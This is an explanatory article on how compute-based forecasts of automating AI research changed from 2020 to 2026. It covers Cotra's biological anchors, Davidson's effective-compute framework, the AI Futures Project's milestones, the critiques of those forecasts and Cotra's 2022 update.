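# How estimates of the compute needed to automate AI research changed, 2020 to 2026

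## What is being estimated, and in what units?

Compute-based forecasting is a way of guessing when AI will reach some level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a computer must do to train a system with that ability, and then when a company will have the chips, money and methods to do it. The ability that matters most here is AI research, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build the next AI, and progress may then be much faster.

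Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for these forecasts in 2020 with a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended it in 2023 into a model of how quickly AI would take over human work, including research. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small team of forecasters, published AI 2027, a scenario of the next few years, and it has since revised its dates. Each forecast includes some figure for what its milestone would require, but the figures differ in their units, base years and milestones. A reader who compares them directly will see changes of mind where there were none, and may miss some real ones.

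### Training compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and the FLOP used to run it afterwards are counted separately. People write these large totals with an exponent, so 1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so 1e27 is two OOMs above 1e25.

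FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed. The total FLOP used in a run is the top speed of each chip times the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of top speed that the run achieves. An estimate on the forum LessWrong, under *My picture of the present in AI*, does this calculation for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined top speed of about 4e20 FLOP/s in a low-precision number format, and three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3e27 FLOP. This is a guess based on the hardware Anthropic probably had, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

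Most published figures are guesses of this type. When a developer reveals enough, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, calculates training compute from hardware and time, or from model size and data. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this second method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before they answer.

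The totals also leave out a lot of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run as "training compute", not the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 for GPT-4, from 2023. The first model above 1e26 in Epoch's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It took about 4.6e26. Epoch's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26.

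Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a newer and larger figure, which the New York Times published in October 2026 and which Parekh says rests on Epoch's estimates. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 1e27. OpenAI's own remarks are consistent with this. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company called Astra's training run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs. So 1e27 seems a fair round figure for the largest runs of 2026, give or take a factor of two or three.

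Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. That is about 5e26 FLOP a month, or enough to train Grok 4 once.

### Effective compute

Training a model to a given level of capability takes fewer FLOP in 2026 than it did in 2020, because researchers have found better ways to train models. This fall in required training compute over time is called algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles, an equally good model takes half as many FLOP to train.

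To put runs from different years on one scale, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies physical compute by the quality of the software and calls the product effective compute. His illustration is that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that exchange rate a run of 1e27 physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 1e28 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Physical compute is itself a matter of how much money a developer spends and how much arithmetic a dollar buys, so the full identity for the largest training run is:

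effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms all raise the same total, so a forecaster who is wrong about one of them can still get the total nearly right if an error in another cancels it.

An effective-compute figure can't be interpreted without its base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows 27-fold in three years, so a requirement of 1e36 FLOP in 2020 algorithms is the same as one of about 4e34 FLOP in 2023 algorithms. Someone who saw the two figures in separate reports might think the second forecaster had cut the requirement by more than an OOM.

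The phrase "in 2020 algorithms" refers to a thought experiment that Davidson describes, in which the experts of 2020 get a huge amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The requirement is the amount with which they would succeed. Nobody can run this experiment, so nobody can check the figure directly. The definition also assumes that some amount would have been enough, and so that new ideas only reduce the compute needed and never make possible what was impossible before. Davidson lists this assumption among the limitations of his framework, and adds that it doesn't separately account for training data or the environments in which models practice. These gaps seem serious, because if the obstacle turns out to be a missing idea, or data that nobody has collected, no finite amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. The framework is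 still useful if the present approach works and only needs to be scaled up, which is the case its users have in mind.

### Requirement, physical need and date

People often run together three quantities:

- the compute requirement, which is the effective compute at which a named milestone arrives, in the algorithms of a fixed year;
- the physical FLOP that a developer would need in some particular later year, which falls as algorithms improve;
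- the date at which the largest affordable training run catches up with that falling physical need.

According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Cotra's report, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then separately estimated how likely it was that anyone could afford that much in a given year. Affordability depended on algorithmic progress, the price of computation and the willingness to spend.

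The same requirement, stated in 2020 algorithms, can imply very different amounts of physical compute in 2030, depending on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Suppose the requirement is 1e36 FLOP, a round number inside the very wide range that the early forecasts covered. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, a pace within the range that Cotra considered, four doublings by 2030 make a gain of 16 times, and the physical compute needed in that year is about 6e34 FLOP. If efficiency instead triples every year, the gain is about 59,000 times, and the physical compute needed is about 1.7e31 FLOP, which is smaller by a factor of more than 3,000.

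Getting a date from the example requires a projection of the compute supply. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The example assumes that the largest training run of 2026 uses 1e27 physical FLOP and, generously, that the fivefold annual growth continues.

| | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Efficiency triples every year |
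|---|---|---|
| Gain from algorithms, 2020 to 2030 | 16 times | about 59,000 times |
| Physical need in 2030 | about 6e34 FLOP | about 1.7e31 FLOP |
| Largest run of 2026, in 2020 algorithms | about 5e27 FLOP | about 7e29 FLOP |
| Supply meets the requirement | about 2036 | about 2031 |

So the date moves by five years while the requirement stands still. (The dates only illustrate the arithmetic. They are not forecasts.)

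The same calculations show how much an error in the requirement changes the estimated date. In the faster column, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a requirement ten times larger (one OOM) delays the milestone by only about ten months. In the slower column, the delay is about fifteen months. The delay gets longer if growth slows. Davidson expected growth from human investment alone to start at about 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year and to drop to about 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take up a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At 0.4 OOMs a year, a requirement one OOM larger would delay the milestone by two and a half years.

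Davidson's result is the clearest real case of a forecast date changing while the estimated compute requirement stayed the same. He used Cotra's probability distribution for the requirement unchanged, but his median year for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, while her framework gave 2053. The ten-year difference came from larger maximum spending on training, the help that partly capable AI gives to further progress, and the possibility of using very large amounts of compute to run the finished models.

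### The milestones

Forecasters have attached their figures to at least five different achievements. From the easiest to the hardest, they run roughly as follows.

The automated coder is the lowest bar. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human researchers may still be deciding what to build at that point.

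AI 2027 used a similar milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The superhuman coder is somewhat harder to reach than the automated coder.

Full automation of AI research means that AI not only writes the code but also chooses the experiments, notices when a result is wrong and decides what to try next. Forecasters differ on which work they include. Davidson, for instance, reports separate results for "software and hardware R&D", which includes designing chips as well as algorithms.

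The next milestone is AI that can do all cognitive tasks, meaning any work that a person could in principle do remotely. Davidson places it above automating research and development, which he assumes is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He requires the AI to meet the standard of a human professional, while the AI Futures Project requires it to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and calls it Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

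Cotra's target is transformative AI, which means AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the industrial revolution. It usually goes at the top of the list because an effect that large requires deployment as well as ability. But its place is the least certain of the five, because the definition specifies an effect and not the skills needed to produce it. Davidson remarks that AI able to do half of all cognitive tasks might already have an impact close to transformative.

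A smaller requirement in a later forecast may therefore reflect only an easier milestone. A milestone can also require either that AI be able to *perform* the tasks or that it *automate* them. For Davidson, automation also requires enough compute to run as many copies as it would take to replace the people now doing the work. Training compute determines only whether AI can perform the tasks. Sometimes the later figure is not in FLOP. For example, the AI Futures Project states its threshold for the automated coder as a length of time, which has no fixed conversion to FLOP.

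### Two meanings of "horizon"

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The LessWrong discussion *Reevaluating AI 2027* lists 80% time horizons of 38 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). GPT-5 therefore succeeded about four times in five at software tasks that would take a skilled human 38 minutes.

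Cotra's horizon length has a similar name but describes training. It is, as Epoch AI puts it, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model during training helped. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a model that learns to run a company, it might be months of business. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a human does in a second, which for a language model is three or four words. Her range ran from one subjective second to a billion, or about 32 years. A longer horizon length means that more data is needed to test each change, which increases the compute requirement. Cotra named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

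Horizon length is thus an input to the estimate of training compute, while the other quantity is a test result for a finished model. The two can differ greatly. A language model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback at every word, so the horizon length for that part of its training is below one subjective second. Once trained, the same model may complete tasks that take a person an hour. In 2020 it was not known how far short-horizon training would carry over to long tasks, and much of that year's estimate of the compute required depended on the answer.

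## How did the 2020 biological anchors report reach its figure?

In 2020 nobody had trained a model that could transform the economy or knew how large one would have to be. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore started from the human brain, the only thing that already had the abilities in question. A biological anchor is an amount of computation found in nature, such as what a brain does over a lifetime, used as a first guess at what a machine would need. Cotra used several because it isn't obvious which natural process corresponds to training a model. It might be a person's upbringing or all of animal evolution, and the amounts of computation in those two processes differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

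Ajeya Cotra gave most of the weight to a calculation that bases the model's size on the brain and the amount of training on experience with neural networks up to 2020.

### The size of the model

Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had studied how much computation the brain does. He estimated that it has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If reproducing each signal takes at most a few FLOP, the brain does between 1e13 and 1e16 FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate was 1e15 FLOP/s. The weakest part of this calculation is the number of FLOP per signal, because a synapse doesn't do arithmetic and people disagree about how much of its chemistry a computer would have to imitate.

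For the model itself, she raised the figure by one OOM, to 1e16. Some adjustment is necessary because machine learning improves from decade to decade while brains stay the same, so a forecaster who simply equated the two would have got the same answer in 1980 as in 2020. The size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, had found that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. On the other hand, evolution had to give people many abilities that a useful model could do without.

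Cotra also compared the result with animals. On her scale, the models of 2020 should have been well below mice in ability and only somewhat above bees, and she saw nothing obviously wrong with that. This test is loose because there is no agreed way to compare a language model's abilities with an animal's.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters from the model's speed. Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts, and a network with more of them generally needs more data. In common designs, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters.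 She centred her estimate on 3e14, which is slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

### The training formula

Cotra then calculated the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second, about 1e16 FLOP.
- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds.
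- P is the number of parameters, about 3e14.
- K and α are constants that convert the number of parameters into a number of training samples.

A sample here is one stretch of experience that ends in useful feedback. The number of samples is K × P^α, each sample lasts H subjective seconds, and each second requires F FLOP.

The exponent α determines how fast the amount of data needed grows with model size. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many samples if α is 1, and about 6.3 times as many if α is 0.8, Cotra's median. Theory suggested a value of 1, while experiments with language models had mostly suggested a lower one.

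In a smaller example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With 3e14 parameters, those values give about 6.5e14 samples, or roughly two per parameter. Her published medians imply fewer, between about 3e13 and 3e14. She multiplied whole probability distributions, so the rounded central values don't reproduce her results exactly, but 1e14 is close enough to show how the formula behaves.

With a one-minute horizon, training takes 1e16 × 60 × 1e14, or 6e31 FLOP. With a three-year horizon (about 95 million seconds), the same model and number of samples require about 1e38 FLOP. The longer horizon accounts for the entire increase of more than six orders of magnitude.

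Cotra split the possible horizons into three classes, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treated every order of magnitude within a class as equally likely. She called the three results the neural network anchors.

| Horizon class | Range of H (subjective time) | Middle of the range | Training FLOP with 1e14 samples | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 3e31 | 1e31 |
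| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 3e37 | 1e38 |

### How long is the horizon?

Cotra had no measurement to settle this, so she argued from what a transformative model would have to do. Short horizons seemed good enough for a fair amount of work, including customer service calls, routine research assistance and code completion, where she thought products trained in 2019 and 2020 were already a little useful. She guessed that models trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of human labour or make it much more efficient.

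One of Cotra's two pictures of a transformative model was an automated scientist or engineer that does the hardest parts of research. Such a system would have to learn unfamiliar material about as efficiently as a person does. The training methods of 2020 were far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years to reach a level that professional players reach in a few. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. Cotra therefore expected researchers to use it to train a model that could itself learn more efficiently, which is called meta-learning.

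Evolution seems to have produced animals that learn quickly in a similar way, by selecting among animals that lived for months or years. If a training run has to find the same ability, telling which of two similar models learns better may take months or years of subjective experience, which would make H very large.

Cotra tested the idea on a smaller case, a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a brain size between a bee's and a mouse's. The formula gave 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. No such model existed in 2020, which is consistent with that high cost but only weakly supports the theory.

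She also gave reasons why H might be much shorter. A person can judge an action as soon as the model takes it, without waiting years for the outcome, and the model can also learn by imitating experts. Researchers can teach it short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a hard decision, and then train it to produce the result directly. Later reasoning models are trained in a broadly similar way. Skills learned over short stretches may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, learned with a horizon of about two minutes although a game lasts around twenty, and its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

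Most real training would mix skills with short and long horizons, so Cotra calculated the average horizon for one simple mixture. In it, a share q of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000. In 2020 there was no way to measure q. Cotra had begun the project leaning towards long horizons and ended it very uncertain. She wrote that differing intuitions about horizon length seemed to explain much of the disagreement about dates among the people she had talked to.

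### The other three anchors

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as 100 people could read in their lifetimes. The resulting median of 1e27 FLOP still seemed far too low to her. It implied a real chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model, and none had. It also implied that investors had drastically undervalued AI.

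For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the formula but replaced 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched over short recipes for building brains rather than over brains directly. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, this gives a median of about 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design a network with so few parameters for its computing speed, but she thought the genome might indicate how much long-horizon learning an ordinary network needs. The video game case counted against this anchor, because if a mouse genome's worth of parameters were enough, the game-learning model would have cost a little over $2 million, and she would have expected someone to have built it.

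The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra took that period to be about 1e16 seconds and assumed 1e21 creatures alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP/s). Multiplying these gives 1e41 FLOP. She could think of ways to use less computation than evolution did, such as smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, but she didn't lower the figure, partly for simplicity and partly because she might have missed some of evolution's computation.

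### Weights and the combined estimate

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of very low compute requirements. AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if that much compute could transform the economy, some company would have noticed. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero. Between 1e23 and 1e27 she applied a discount that shrank as the requirement rose, and above 1e27 she changed nothing. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and had little effect on the others.

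Then she gave each anchor a weight, meaning the probability that it best describes the smallest amount of compute that would work.

| Anchor | Median requirement, in 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
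| None of these | more than any anchor implies | 10% |

(Epoch AI's 2022 summary has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, and a few different medians. The table follows Cotra's own text.)

Cotra based the weights on two judgements about the hypotheses that required the most compute. The first was a 90% chance that the compute of evolution, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She argued that AlphaStar's training run used less compute than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the jellyfish-like animals that had the first nervous systems. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50%. The second was an 80% chance that the compute given by the long-horizon calculation, or less, would be enough, though she could understand a reader who said one in three. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected human feedback and similar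 methods to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but thought they were less likely to shorten it to seconds.

The table gives a rough estimate of the combined distribution's median. The three anchors with the lowest medians have 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30%, so the halfway point falls near the medium-horizon anchor's median. The distributions overlap, and the upper parts of the lower ones raise the combined median slightly, to around 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The combined distribution spans many orders of magnitude, with a quarter of the weight on anchors with medians of 1e31 or less and another quarter on anchors with medians of 1e38 or more.

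### From the requirement to a date

Cotra next estimated how much compute the largest training run could use in each later year. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a ceiling she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million.

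For algorithms she relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers had been working directly on the efficiency of image recognition. The requirement would halve every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, with a limit on the total gain of 100 times for the cheapest anchors and 100,000 times for evolution. (Her model underestimated the growth of effective compute, according to a later analysis relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*)

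The table below shows approximately what these assumptions give if US GDP grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. It leaves out the gradual flattening of Cotra's curves.

| | 2025 | 2031 | 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $8 billion | about $540 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | 2e18 | 7e20 |
| Physical compute | 4e26 | 2e28 | 4e32 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | about 3 times | about 10 times | up to 1,000 times |
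| Compute in 2020 algorithms | about 1e27 | about 2e29 | up to 4e35 |

The full model gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. By 2031, the largest training run has passed the lifetime anchor's median but is still well short of the short-horizon anchor's. Most of the probability by then comes from the larger part of the lifetime anchor's 5% weight and the lower tail of the short-horizon anchor's 20% weight. By 2052, the largest run has reached the middle of the combined distribution. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where no anchor works.

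The physical compute for 2025 turned out to be a good guess, close to what Grok 4 used that year.

These are the probabilities that someone could afford to train a transformative model, and the model itself might arrive earlier or later. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her framework overstated the chances in the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and understated them in the long term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She rounded her median to 2050.

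### The objections of 2021 and 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the whole method in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection was that a brain and an AI system use computation in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to what the other needs. He thought people would eventually build AGI with ideas that nobody had in 2020, not by running 2020 methods at the size of a brain. As a precedent, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast, which used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in about 2010.

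Scott Alexander discussed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki's copy of his essay, Yudkowsky offered, with some embarrassment, one argument on the method's own terms. He argued that Moravec went wrong by leaving out training, and that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He added that new ideas would tend to move AI from the inefficient end of this range towards the efficient one.

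That interval, from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, is close to the one Cotra's anchors already cover. Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much can be known within it. Cotra spread probabilities over the interval and assumed the compute requirement would halve every few years. Yudkowsky thought it would fall in jumps whose size and timing nobody can predict, in which case a median of 2050 would be of little use to a reader.

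Holden Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report didn't depend on transformative AI arriving in the way it described. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he helped run the foundation that had commissioned the report. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful, because it limits the range of reasonable dates. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to get transformative AI, so the date when somebody could afford it is a soft upper bound, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward.

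This seems a good partial answer to Yudkowsky. If new ideas mostly reduce the compute needed, Cotra's dates are too late and 2050 still works as an upper bound. But this reading gives up the median as a best guess. It also requires the high-compute anchors to be sound, because the bound is no use if the brute-force method would fail with any amount of compute people could afford. The case for their soundness depends mostly on Cotra's 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon calculation, or less, would be enough, and she could see how a reasonable person might say one in three.

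Another worry was that a few uncertain inputs determine the result, while the biology makes it look more precise than it is. For example, changing q from 0.8 to 0.2 in the mixture calculation raises the requirement by about five OOMs. In Cotra's projection, effective compute grows by roughly 0.4 OOMs a year before spending reaches its ceiling, so that one change delays the date by about thirteen years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, recalls going through her spreadsheet, changing the inputs he thought were wrong, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic can fairly ask whether people in such cases choose inputs to fit the intuitions they already have. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

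When Cotra released the report in 2020, in a forum post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". She also supplied a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares these with her best guess. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. The conservative median is 2090. One admiring reader, commenting under her post, compared the framework to a climate model and pointed out that even someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can use it, by entering a higher requirement and a different trend. This flexibility is a strength, but it also means that two people who both cite "biological anchors" for a date may have used entirely different inputs.

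Outside researchers soon scrutinised two of the inputs. In March 2022 DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which found that the best amount of training data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters. In a discussion that nostalgebraist (2022) opened on the Alignment Forum, Jacob Hilton calculated the effect on Cotra's formula. The exponent α rises from 0.8 to 1, and a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day needs ten times as much compute as she had estimated. DeepMind had found that smaller models trained on more data perform better for the same compute, but the requirement rises only because Cotra had fixed the number of parameters by analogy with the brain.

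Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that they differed substantially from Cotra on the price of hardware, the willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms. They expected algorithms to improve faster than she did, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but they expected much less spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Cotra's model gives a 20% chance by 2050 with these inputs, compared with 46% or 47% with her own.

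The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low. At the prices they estimated, $35 million buys about 2.5e25 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4 had used by 2023 and far less than Grok-3 used in early 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was better. In August 2022, she moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

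## Why did the target move from transformative AI to automated AI research?

Cotra's 2020 target was a change in the world economy. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said transformative AI would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She imagined a model with that effect would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research.

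In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra published an update that lowered the bar for transformative AI. She now thought it would be enough for AI to do most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering, because that would speed up AI progress many times over and soon produce the AI that automates the rest.

### Why the first threshold may settle the date

Cotra gave a simplified example in which the field needs ten more years of human work to build an AI scientist. If researchers get AI that makes the field ten times faster, they need only one more year. The date of the AI scientist then depends mostly on when the research-automating AI arrives. That AI should be easier to build because it has to automate only one field instead of all of them.

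The argument also works in units of compute. Suppose automating research takes 1e30 FLOP and automating the whole economy takes 1e36, both using 2020 algorithms. Effective compute then has to grow by six orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the two. At the 0.7 OOMs a year that Davidson expected from human investment, this would take between eight and nine years. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a median guess of about six OOMs in the first year after AI fully automates research inside a company, if the company goes as fast as it can.

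On that guess, the second threshold comes about a year after the first, and a two-OOM error in the higher requirement shifts the forecast date by only a few months. If automated research adds just one OOM a year, the gap is six years and the higher requirement still matters a lot. Nobody has yet observed a company with fully automated research, so choosing between these figures is a matter of judgement.

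Later forecasters kept the same order of events. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, gives dates for the full automation of coding and for the superintelligence that might follow.

### Why AI research may be easy to automate

Cotra thought AI development suited the kind of training that already worked. Code is plentiful, and developers can train on public code, companies' private code, recordings of what software engineers type, and exercises written by slightly smaller models. A program also contains most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it.

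Feedback is also quick, since a computer can often test a program in seconds. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* explains that developers mostly train models to predict the next word, with a little training on simple coding problems and short essays, because these tasks are easy to grade and need little time or compute. A model in a data centre can't practise founding a company a billion times a day, but it can try out many small changes to a network's design or training procedure. Cotra expected this kind of brute-force search to produce some progress.

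AI research also requires no physical work. Machine-learning experiments run on the same kind of computer as the AI, whereas an AI chemist needs a laboratory.

AI companies have strong reasons to automate AI research first. They understand the work well, they can use a model on their own code without having to persuade customers, and they gain on their rivals if it helps. Automating the whole economy requires the consent of many more people. One reader of Cotra's update doubted that officials and voters would let AI take over management decisions everywhere, and pointed out that governments tightly restrict nuclear power and human cloning. This objection applies less to a tool that a company uses internally.

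### Reasons for doubt

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software engineering tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast falls to tasks that would take hours or days. This supports Cotra's view of coding, but research also requires choosing promising questions and noticing when a result is misleading, and there is no quick test for either.

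Long projects are another difficulty, because a researcher may learn only after months that the first step was a mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) responds that long projects mostly break down into short ones. One programmer might take a month to build an online shop, but a team would divide the work into parts such as a checkout page and an inventory panel. Very few year-long tasks are a single unit of work in the way that typing a command is.

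A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suspected that AI does well on huge software tasks partly because they are easy to divide into parts. The commenter thought that a giant human team working the same way would make a huge number of mistakes that the tests didn't cover. Research is probably harder to divide than building an online shop, because the result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next.

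The most serious doubt concerns compute. Another reader of Cotra's update questioned whether human labour was the main thing holding AI research back. Some of the fast benchmark progress that had impressed her came from simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with a lot of compute, and removing the humans wouldn't make the computers go any faster. A short formula shows what is at stake. Let w be the share of a project's time spent waiting for experiments, and let AI make everything else s times faster. Then

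overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If w is 30%, even infinitely fast AI researchers would make the project only 3.3 times faster. The tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example requires w to be below 10%. Better researchers could reduce w by running smaller or better-chosen experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

Partial automation would speed up AI progress even less. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* concludes that AI able to complete self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks probably wouldn't speed up progress enough to bring later milestones much closer.

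### Cotra's update of August 2022

The lower bar affected the compute requirement mainly through horizon length. In 2020, Cotra had leaned towards long horizons because she thought transformative models would need to learn new skills efficiently. In 2022 she decided that the first ones could manage without this ability. She expected coding models with inefficient, short-horizon training to speed up AI research before efficient learners arrived.

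Cotra hadn't seen much evidence that efficient learning now took less compute to train. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, but a person would see such a pattern almost at once, so this wasn't the slow learning she had in mind. Some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learns video games. It needed a couple of hours per game to learn facts, such as which way the paddle moves, that she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several games and then played a new one decently after a few hours.

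She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a typical 32 seconds for her old short-horizon class, so a model of the same size needs 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

| Probability of transformative AI | Year in her 2020 view | Year in her 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
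| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

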